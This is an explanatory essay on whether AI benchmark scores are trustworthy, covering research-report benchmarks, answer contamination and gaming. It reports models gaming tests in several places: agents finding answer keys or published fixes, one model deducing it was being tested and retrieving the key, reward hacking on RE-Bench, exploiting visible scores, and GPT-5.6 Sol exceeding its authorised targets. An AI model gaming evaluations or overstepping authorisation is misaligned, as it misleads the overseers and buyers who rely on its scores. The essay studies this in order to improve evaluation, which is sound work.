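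Sometimes the evidence an analyst needs doesn't exist. *LiveBrowseComp* simulated this by removing every supporting document from the BrowseComp-Plus library while leaving the distracting ones in place. Six models then solved an average of 6.2% of the questions, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. Fruitless searching seems to have led them away from answers they already knew. Part of the drop may be reasonable caution, because an analyst who finds no support for a hunch should probably give it up, but BrowseComp gives no credit for doing so.

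*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested how agents handle unreliable sources. It gave agents 70 management consulting assignments, each with two to four files containing deliberate problems, such as a footnote that contradicts the main text or tables that use different units. Former consultants graded the reports. An acceptable report had to pass at least 80% of a list of factual checks and average at least 2.5 out of 3 on five criteria, with no zeros. OpenAI's o3 deep research agent produced acceptable reports for 15.7% of the assignments, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 12.9% each.

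Supplying the documents removed most of the difficulty on BrowseComp-Plus, but the agents here usually failed even though they had key documents from the start. However, the standard was strict, and some of Claude's failures involved trouble opening files, which a better scaffold might prevent.

### Grading whole reports

Several benchmarks now grade complete research reports. For *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people with a strong technical background wrote 101 open-ended requests and 2,593 criteria for judging the responses. Some criteria cover points that a request only implies, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Each criterion carries a weight between −5 and 5, and an AI grader decides whether the report meets it fully, partly or not at all. If a report fully meets a criterion worth 5, partly meets one worth 3 and makes an error weighted −4, it scores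 2.5 of 8 possible points, or 31%.

In 2025, Gemini's deep research agent scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. In nearly half of the failures, the agents either missed implied requirements or listed findings without connecting them.

*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from existing expert articles. In each of its 132 tasks, an agent investigates the subject of an article without using the article itself. The benchmark uses 9,430 criteria in total to check which of the experts' facts and conclusions appear in the agents' reports.

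Meituan, a Chinese technology company, compared its own agent with commercial ones on both benchmarks in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). The table shows the results for two of the commercial agents next to the BrowseComp scores that OpenAI reported for their underlying models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | BrowseComp | ResearchRubrics | DeepResearch Bench II |
|---|---|---|---|
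| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | 74.2 | 47.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 | 72.9 | 48.2 |

The change over time is more informative than the levels, which can't be compared directly because a report may be excellent without containing every fact in one expert's article. Between OpenAI's first deep research agent and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of BrowseComp questions missed fell by about four fifths, from around half to under 10%. On ResearchRubrics, the shortfall of OpenAI's agent shrank by only about a quarter, from 33.6 to 25.8 points. This suggests the gain in browsing carried over only partly to report writing. The comparison is rough, because the first ResearchRubrics scores came some months after the first BrowseComp scores, and the two rounds of grading may have differed.

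On DeepResearch Bench II, the agent running GPT-5.6 Sol met 87% of the criteria for presentation and 52% of those for analysis, but only 42% of those for recalling information. It left out more than half of the facts that experts considered worth including, even though it can find almost any fact it is asked for. To write a report, an agent has to decide what to look for, which BrowseComp questions already specify. Experts may also disagree about which facts matter, so a perfect score would be an unreasonable target.

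Better elicitation can close some of the gap. When Meituan moved an older version of its model from a simple scaffold to one where several agents plan the report, research separate sections and edit the result, its score on *DeepResearch Bench II* rose from 33.1% to 48.7%. The top score on Mercor's leaderboard for the benchmark, which uses 130 of the tasks, is 56.1%. The best of 16 agents scored a similar 57.0% on *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which measures how broadly and deeply a report covers its subject.

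### The case for short answers

According to InfoQ, OpenAI said that BrowseComp measures persistence and creativity in finding information, and compared the benchmark to programming competitions, which are an incomplete but useful test of coding agents. OpenAI didn't present it as a test of research as a whole. BrowseComp covers the narrower skills well, except for the questions that models can answer from memory.

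Short answers also make grading far more reliable. A grader only has to decide whether "Ilse Varga" matches the answer key. Sharma and colleagues compared AI graders with human experts on whether reports met each criterion. Agreement was between 0.72 and 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.55 when graders could award partial credit. Longer reports also tended to score higher, perhaps only because they covered more of the criteria.

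Scores on some report benchmarks are hard to interpret. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), the predecessor of DeepResearch Bench II, has an AI grader compare each report with one that Gemini's agent wrote in April 2025, so a score of 50 means that the grader rated the two equally good. A five-point rise on BrowseComp means 63 more correct answers, but it is hard to say what a rise from 50 to 55 on DeepResearch Bench would mean for a reader of the reports.

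Search is also a large part of research, and an agent that gives up after two searches will write a poor report even if it handles conflicting sources well. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Characterizing Deep Research* that broad exploration requiring a lot of reasoning defines deep research, and that the long report at the end is secondary. They propose grading the main claims an agent uncovers separately from its writing. Reports on DeepResearch Bench II scored low on recalling information and lost more marks for missing facts than for poor presentation, which supports this emphasis.

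In some jobs, most of the work is finding a fact. A patent examiner looking for an earlier description of an invention has a list of features and must find a document that matches them, much as a BrowseComp agent has clues and must find a name. Gains on BrowseComp are more likely to carry over to the examiner's search than to the council's question about buses.

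## Contamination by answers a model has seen or can look up

A high score on BrowseComp is evidence of search skill only if the agent found its answers through the search that each question calls for. The premise of earned scores applies the same condition to every benchmark. Contamination breaks this premise, and a model can get access to the answers in three ways.

Suppose someone posts the invented question about Ilse Varga, the fencing botanist, on a web page with its answer. A developer may later include that page in training data, so that the model recalls her name without searching. An agent that wasn't trained on the page may find it while searching for botanists. An agent may also infer from such an odd question that it is being tested, and search for the test itself. Disconnecting the agent from the web prevents the last two, but an examiner can't remove an answer the model has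 memorized.

### How much leaked answers add to a score

If a model gets every leaked item right, then

observed score = *L* + (1 − *L*)*p*

where *L* is the share of leaked items and *p* is the model's accuracy on the rest. With an accuracy of 60% on the rest, a model scores 64% if 10% of the items have leaked (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60). If eleven of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions have leaked, *L* is 0.87% and the same model scores 60.3%. Eleven leaks can't add even one point to any model's score, because they make up less than 1% of the questions.

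Leaks inflate strong models' scores less, because those models would have answered most of the leaked items correctly anyway. If 10% of the items leak, the score rises four points for a model with a true accuracy of 60%, but one point for a model at 90%.

If all models have access to the same tenth of the answers, real gaps between them shrink a little. True accuracies of 60% and 80% become scores of 64% and 82%. Unequal access does more damage because it can change the ranking. A model that scores 62% without leaked answers would rank below one whose score leaks had raised from 60% to 64%. Unlike wrong answer keys, which tend to hide progress, contamination can also create the appearance of it. A developer could report a four-point gain for a new model that is no better than the old one if a tenth of the answers had entered the training data in the meantime.

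### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to contamination because programmers have already fixed all of its problems in public, so the fixes may be in the code a model learned from. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for two reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

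One reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem, over 15 turns, to draw out what they had memorized. For some problems, the models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description. Gemini did this when given only a problem's ID. GPT-5 was given the fixes and might have leaked hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the clearest cases for this. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems the models had memorized, so *L* is unknown.

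The other reason was faulty marking. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests accept only code that uses a particular function name that the problem description never mentions. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply it, so contamination helps most on problems that a model without that memory is likely to fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning referred to a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention. It had apparently learned about the parameter from the software's release notes.

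OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in models' ability to develop real software. Anthropic's evidence suggests that this goes too far. Its Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic checked whether memory explained the difference. According to the system card, the report released with Mythos Preview, a Claude-based auditor compared each solution with the original fix and looked for signs of copying, such as identical comments. Anthropic then dropped every problem that any of the models seemed to remember. At a strict setting that removed 8% to 15% of the problems, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points on any of three versions of SWE-bench, so most of its 13-point lead on SWE-bench Verified remained.

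The auditor may have missed solutions that a model remembered but wrote in different words, and OpenAI's audit gives some reason to suspect this. OpenAI's reviewers found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 that the reviewers thought extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. It may have passed some of these without remembering the solutions, because the problems were easier than the reviewers believed or because a strong model can guess a conventional function name. But Anthropic also thinks its results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems. Memorisation probably inflates the highest scores on SWE-bench Verified without accounting for most of the gain.

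Developers try to keep benchmarks out of training data. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, or that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with one. It also filtered out documents containing canary strings, distinctive runs of characters that benchmark makers add to their files so that developers can recognise and exclude them. These filters work poorly when someone rephrases a question or copies it without the canary string.

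Rephrased questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, got past all three filters. On one of them, Opus 4.5's working led to the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but the model gave the correct answer, 237. A correct answer after wrong working is a strong sign of memorisation, but it appears only if the model shows its working and the working is wrong.

Another check is to remove a model's tools on a test that should require them. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of BrowseComp's questions with no web access and no separate thinking stage. The model reached some of these answers through long deductions from what it knew rather than by recalling them. Among short responses, the figure was 15.1%, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. Even if 15.1% of the answers had leaked, the model would need 84.6% accuracy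 on the rest to reach its actual score of 86.9%, so contamination of this kind would have added little more than two points.

### Answers that agents come across

An agent with web access can also look up a benchmark's answers during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a Scale AI study, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They recorded every source the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if any of them was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

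The agents found online copies of the questions and answers for about 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam, 2% to 4% of GPQA, and about 1% of SimpleQA. Access to the official files for the first two was restricted, but other users had uploaded open copies, sometimes after removing the canary string. In one example, an agent compared its own answer with the official one and submitted the official one.

Han and colleagues then reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. This is better evidence than a comparison between contaminated and clean questions, which may differ in difficulty. However, a 15-point drop on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall exam score by only about half a point, which could change a close ranking but little else.

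The half-point estimate may be too low, because Han and colleagues looked only for Hugging Face pages with the benchmark's name in their address. When they limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. Some of the later pages may have contained answers, though others may just have been useful. The problem also depends on the search tool, since agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in the same study.

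Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, used an AI grader to look for answers in the text of the pages themselves. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. The agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set, and about 1% in the newer MedXpertQA. It usually adopted an answer within a turn or two of seeing it.

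Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4% on a medical subset of Humanity's Last Exam. Copied answers alone probably account for less than that. The agent they tested scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those where its search results included no suspicious web addresses, a difference of four percentage points. But it found explicit answers to only three questions, which could add at most about two points to its score.

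A suspicious web address in the search results is a poor sign of copying. On MedQA, another set of medical exam questions, Tongyi Deep Research scored 88.0% when its results included such addresses and 92.8% when they didn't, perhaps because it searched longer on harder questions and so came across more of them.

Even widespread leaks may have little effect on a strong model's score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without it.

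The usual defence is a blocklist of websites that the agent may not open. But copies of the answers turn up in places nobody thought to block, and a leak can come from a site the agent needs. Valyu, a research agent that appears to search curated sources instead of the open web, found no answers on MedQA. Its leak rate on PubMedQA was 78%, because that benchmark is built from medical research articles that Valyu searches.

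For this reason, Anthropic combines a blocklist with other checks when it runs Humanity's Last Exam with web access. A second model reads the record of each run and flags possible cheating, people review the flagged cases, and confirmed cases count as wrong answers. These checks can also miss cases. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved version of the checks found three more cases after publication, and the model's score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

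### Agents that look for the test

Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) reported on 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. When they reviewed the logs, they found agents that had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its answers in unintended ways on eleven of BrowseComp's 1,266 problems. In nine of these, the model came across leaked answers on the web. In the other two, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, it searched at length without success, then inferred that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and obtained the answer key. Anthropic believes this is the first documented case of a model doing so without knowing beforehand which benchmark it was taking.

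The leaks had very little effect on the score. When Anthropic blocked their sources and reran the eleven problems, the model still got eight right, so its score fell by only three problems, from 86.81% to 86.57%. The model could evidently have found most of the eleven answers by ordinary searching.

The model tried to get the answers more often than its score shows. The Decoder reports that it tried on 16 further problems and failed for technical reasons. In four cases the model searched only for the benchmark, stopped looking for the answer itself, and never gave a usable reply, so this behaviour can also lower a score.

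These eleven cases come from a set-up in which a lead agent assigns searches to several others. The agents reached unintended solutions on 0.87% of the problems, compared with 0.24% for a single agent working alone. Testers who use more agents and computing power to bring out a model's best performance may also give it more chances to find the answers.

Anthropic does not regard the behaviour as a failure of alignment, since nobody had told the model to restrict its search. At work, looking for an existing answer is often the right thing to do. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a run on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, in which Claude Opus 4.8 found the published fix and copied it. The paper points out that the score then measured the ability to find and transcribe a public answer. But most of the problems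 that companies pay programmers to solve don't have a published fix.

### Private, rewritten and fresh questions

OpenAI recommends that benchmark makers keep their questions private, but acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. It also makes it hard for outsiders to check the answer key, as FutureHouse checked the one for Humanity's Last Exam. Publishing the logs of an agent's searches can still reveal private questions.

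Another option is to rewrite public questions so that a memorised answer is wrong. Anthropic did this with CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, after finding most of its questions and answers in Mythos Preview's training data. Anthropic's staff changed the question or image in 100 items, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the new versions than on the originals. The new versions may have been slightly easier, but heavy reliance on memorised answers should have made scores fall. Finding answers in training data therefore doesn't prove that a model's score depends on them.

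Rewriting a question only works if the new version is about as hard as the original. Anthropic left MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, out of its report because many of the questions were in the training data and it could not produce enough equivalent versions.

A model can't have memorised answers to questions written after its training data ends. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place in March, too late for either Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 to have trained on it. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% without tools and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%, a gain that memorised solutions can't explain. Two of the three AI judges were Anthropic models, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault with 58 of Mythos Preview's 60 proofs.

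OpenAI's September 2026 results allow a direct comparison between old and new items on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark based on past software vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that models' exposure to these vulnerabilities might have affected their scores, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities dated June to August 2026.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitBench, June–August 2026 |
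|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5 | 5.5 |
| Gap | 21.5 | 33.5 |

Both models' scores fell by more than 60 points, but Astra stayed ahead and its lead grew. Part of that growth comes from a limit on the number of turns, which lowered Sol's score. With looser limits Sol scored 11.5%, and the gap was 27.5 points. The gap on the old items may also understate the difference between the models, because Astra had reached the maximum score.

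Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If the fresh items were exactly as hard as the old ones, the leak formula would imply that 76% of the old answers had leaked to Sol (using its score of 11.5%) and all of them to Astra. The fresh items are probably also harder. OpenAI warns that some may be impossible under the test conditions. If a quarter were, Astra's 39.0% would equal a score of 52% on the rest. With only 20 fresh items, one unusually hard item can also change a score by up to five points.

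The comparison covers only two models, so it is weak evidence about ranking in general. Astra also led Sol by 88.0% to 55.9% on SRE-Bench, the other new cybersecurity benchmark that OpenAI used to check for exposure to old vulnerabilities. A security team would have chosen the same model from the old scores as from the new ones, but it would have greatly overestimated Astra's success on new vulnerabilities if it had taken the 100% as a forecast.

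## Gaming, or scores that rise without the ability

Gaming means raising a score without raising the ability the test should measure. Unlike contamination, it doesn't require any answers to leak. For example, a learner driver who practises only on the roads around the test centre may pass without being able to drive well elsewhere. Developers can game a benchmark by training a model on tasks similar to those in the test, or by choosing which results to publish. A model can also game it during the test by satisfying the grader without doing the task.

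### Training for the test

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues measured how much training on test-like data can improve a model's results. They trained three versions of a small language model that differed only in whether none, 30% or 70% of their training examples came from conversations on LMArena, a voting leaderboard then called Chatbot Arena. An AI judge compared their answers to 500 difficult requests from the leaderboard with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a similar model. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so neither version trained on leaderboard data beat the one trained without it.

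The improvement was therefore specific to the leaderboard, and a buyer would have been wrong to take the doubled win rate for a general improvement. There was no reason to expect chat transcripts to teach a model more chemistry. The gain may still have been useful, since people whose requests resemble those of LMArena's users might also prefer the new answers. Some of it may also have come from a style that the AI judge happens to like.

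A developer can train for a test using only a description of its questions. *How to game the METR plot*, an online essay, makes this point about METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. During 2025, the time horizons of leading models rose from one hour to four, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Descriptions of the tasks are public, and many of the tasks are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, so a developer could buy more training examples of both. Small gains in accuracy also have large effects on the time horizon. One commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had about twice the time horizon of GPT-5, though it solved 75% of the tasks compared with GPT-5's 70%.

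The essay does not accuse any developer of doing this, and acknowledges that developers have other reasons to train on these subjects. In the comments, METR staff disputed part of its statistical criticism, showing that the exponential trend still appears when they fit different curves. But one of them agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks are among the main reasons people misread the measure.

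### Choosing what to report

A developer can also improve its published score without improving a model. Scores on LMArena depend partly on which users vote, so a developer that enters several variants and publishes only the best result will tend to publish a score inflated by luck. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model under different names, one scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

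Each of those scores had a margin of error of about 21 points. With that much noise, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. The variants presumably differed in quality, so some of the gain would have come from finding a better model, which is ordinary product development if the developer then releases that model. Further votes would also gradually remove the part of the gain due to luck. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta on the same leaderboard.

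On agent benchmarks, developers can also choose the effort setting, the scaffold and the time limit. The notes to OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra show several such choices, including reporting each model's best score at any effort setting. The setting can make a large difference. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5% at the lowest setting and 91.2% at the highest on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench in several programming languages.

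Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well agents learn to solve unfamiliar environments, came from a scaffold with two changed settings. OpenAI says the changes better match real-world performance and were not designed for this benchmark. It gives no score for Astra under the standard settings, so it is unclear how much the changes contributed to Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write "clean, mergeable code". Codex, OpenAI's coding product, uses a similar instruction, so the result may be realistic for Codex users. But some of Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, from 60.6% to 64.5%, may come from the instruction rather than the model.

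Competitors also modify benchmarks. OpenAI compares Astra's 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, with 84.3% for Claude Fable 5.1, but notes that the Claude score comes from a version that Anthropic changed in three ways. Part of the 11.6-point gap may therefore come from differences between the tests. Anthropic also modified the tasks and grading of OSWorld 2.0, but for that benchmark OpenAI used Claude's results under the official settings.

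Such choices can produce contradictory rankings. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) noted that the scores published that launch week would make Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1. Marie doubted this ranking and complained that developers publish very little about how they obtain their scores.

A favourable scaffold helps some models more than others. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three models, each in three scaffolds, on a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. The best and worst scores differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but by 7.5 for Inkling, which scored between 84.1% and 91.6%. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 87.2%, so Inkling ranks above or below it depending on the scaffold.

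### Graders that check the wrong thing

An agent can pass a task without completing it if the grader checks the wrong thing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant ability or fail despite having it. Seven had grading that did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. The table gives the largest effects, including one in a cybersecurity benchmark that Zhu and colleagues repaired as a case study.

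| Benchmark | Defect | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% without solving any task |
| tau-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38% for doing nothing |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
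| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests use too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | The grader accepts answers padded with irrelevant text | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

The impossible airline tasks include requests to change a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should refuse. The grader checks only that the booking database has not changed, so an agent that never replies passes these tasks. Such an agent scored higher than one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Other scores are also hard to interpret, because an agent that scores 50% may have passed all the impossible tasks by doing nothing and completed only 19% of the possible ones.

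Some of these figures, such as the 100% on SWE-Lancer, show what an agent could gain rather than what real agents have gained. The KernelBench figure is more worrying because it comes from rechecking code that an AI system had written.

### Models that exploit the grader

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits such a loophole. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 did this in every run of one task in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. METR thinks this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though RE-Bench's tasks were also harder and used different scaffolds.

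Later studies found very different rates. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models exploited loopholes in anywhere from 0% of runs (Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that the rate was only 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning can teach models to exploit loopholes. According to the survey, such rates apply only to the tasks and scaffold used to measure them.

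*Chasing the Public Score* (2026) shows how this habit can harm users. It tested 13 coding agents on machine-learning tasks that had one visible score and one hidden score. Twelve agents exploited the visible score at least once, in a total of 403 of 1,326 runs, and stronger agents generally did so more. By the thirtieth round, GPT-5.4's exploit rate had reached 97.1%, but its average rank on the hidden scores was only 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents that exploited the visible score early often stopped soon after it became perfect, which left them little chance to improve the hidden one.

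The newest models from the leading American developers may behave better. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks and found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

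Other current models still look for leaked solutions. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and several Chinese models 20 hard programming tasks in an environment with no leaked solution. Nearly all the models looked for one anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui may overcount these attempts, since the most serious category includes listing installed software, which programmers often do for innocent reasons. The study also didn't measure whether such attempts raise scores.

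### How far gaming moves a score

Some tasks that a model passes by gaming are ones it could have solved honestly. The effect on the score is therefore

inflation = *h*(1 − *r*)

where *h* is the share of all tasks that the model passes by gaming, and *r* is the proportion of those that it would have passed anyway.

Cases in which models looked up published fixes provide estimates of *r*, although they are also a form of contamination. Jain found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the fix, so *h* is about 55% of all tasks. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, which implies an *r* of about 74%. Dan and colleagues report that one model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks and still solved 237 of them (68%) when GitHub was blocked. Blocking the internet may also remove legitimate help,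 such as documentation, so the true *r* could be higher.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With an ordinary prompt, they passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. The 15.4-point difference is the inflation only if the models could not have honestly solved any of the tasks they passed by cheating. If they could have solved 70% of those honestly, the inflation would be less than five points. However, models tend to cheat when they are stuck, so that share is probably lower on the hardest tasks, which are also the ones that separate leading models.

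When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because METR then had no data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Even a fairly realistic benchmark can be a poor measure of a model's ability if the model cheats on the most informative tasks.

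Gaming can also exaggerate progress. On SWE-bench Multilingual, with both models at maximum effort, Opus 4.8 beat the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in Cursor's standard scaffold and by 6.0 in the strict one. The strict scaffold erased about 60% of the gain because the older model had barely used the loopholes. Opus 4.8 stayed ahead, but Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from ninth to last among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists.

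### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) applies this to AI. It argues that high scores bring in customers, so developers train for the benchmarks that customers watch. Their models then improve faster on problems that resemble the benchmark than on customers' own problems.

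The last step doesn't follow for every benchmark. Training for a test teaches some skills that also help at work and others that help only on the test, and the balance depends on how closely the test resembles the work. Suppose an insurer tests models on a large and varied sample of its real claims, and experienced staff check every settlement. Training for this test would almost certainly make a model better at settling claims. If the insurer used multiple-choice questions about its policies instead, the model might learn to spot badly written options and score higher without getting better at settling claims, which would mislead the insurer.

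Realistic tasks aren't enough if the grader is weak. A model given real insurance claims to settle, but graded only on whether every box on the form is filled, could learn to fill boxes without settling the claims correctly. The grading criteria therefore have to match the insurer's as closely as the tasks match its work.

The evidence supports a moderate version of the law. Training on LMArena data raised scores on similar requests without helping on MMLU, as the argument from distance predicts. Opus 4.8 lost much, but not all, of its apparent gain when Cursor closed the loopholes. METR's review of AI-written code found that maintainers' acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, though the difference was uncertain. Microsoft presents no measurements of a widening gap. Its claim that a benchmark score carries no information about an untested use also contradicts its recommendation to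 use scores to rule out weak models.

The gap also does not have to widen with each generation. In Jain's tests, GPT-5.5's score fell slightly less in the strict scaffold than GPT-5.4's did at the same effort setting. If the newest models do cheat less, part of the gap may already be closing.

### Scores that are too low

Weak elicitation causes the opposite error, a score that understates the model's ability. A model may fail because it runs out of time, lacks a tool or works in a scaffold that doesn't suit it. For example, a turn limit halved GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench's fresh items. Weak elicitation can also exaggerate progress. If an old model was set up poorly and the new one was measured accurately, the difference between their scores overstates the improvement. A developer that prepares its own model carefully but runs its rivals on default settings exaggerates its model's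 advantage in the same way.

Faulty graders can also understate ability. On the original SWE-bench Pro, 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed because the grader couldn't install its tests over a file the agent had also edited. Dan and colleagues fixed this and clarified instructions that had left out requirements. Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired benchmark, and Astra solves 96.9%.

Precautions against gaming can also make scores too low. METR usually counts every cheating attempt as a failure, which treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, and this is often false. The most useful score for a buyer is one measured with the effort and tools the buyer will use, and it may be well below the developer's maximum.

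### How an outsider can spot a gamed gain

A sudden jump on one benchmark but not on similar ones is a warning sign. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the company, which trains its own coding agent, became suspicious after seeing such a jump. Its agent had been finding the reference solutions in the projects' stored history, and closing that loophole exposed others. An isolated jump isn't proof of gaming, though, because a developer may have trained a real but narrow skill.

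A gain is more likely to be real if most of it remains after someone closes the loopholes, or if scores on hidden tests rise along with scores on visible ones. Fresh items can provide a similar check. An outsider also needs to know whether both models had the same scaffold, effort and time limit, and how many variants the developer tried, because a lead of one or two points means little without that information.

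Records of the agents' runs let outsiders look for cheating directly. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer terminal, now requires them for every successful attempt on its leaderboard. It gives no credit when a model reward hacks, and it removes entries whose submitters cheated. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Reading the records won't catch everything, because the grader may be wrong. *Incident-Arena* (2026) cites a finding that 7.8% of all SWE-bench code changes count as correct even though they fail the developers' own tests.

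The easiest check is to submit an agent that does nothing. Such an agent scored 38% on tau-bench's airline tasks, while an empty submission fails every task on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

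## Whether scores on different tests rise together

A benchmark can have a sound answer key, no leaks and no loopholes, and still measure an ability that matters little at work. The premise of shared ability is that a model's performance on the benchmark correlates with its performance on whole work tasks. Since nobody can test a model on every job, the main statistical argument for this premise relies on comparing benchmarks with one another. If models that do well on one test also do well on tests that look quite different, they will probably do well on untested work too.

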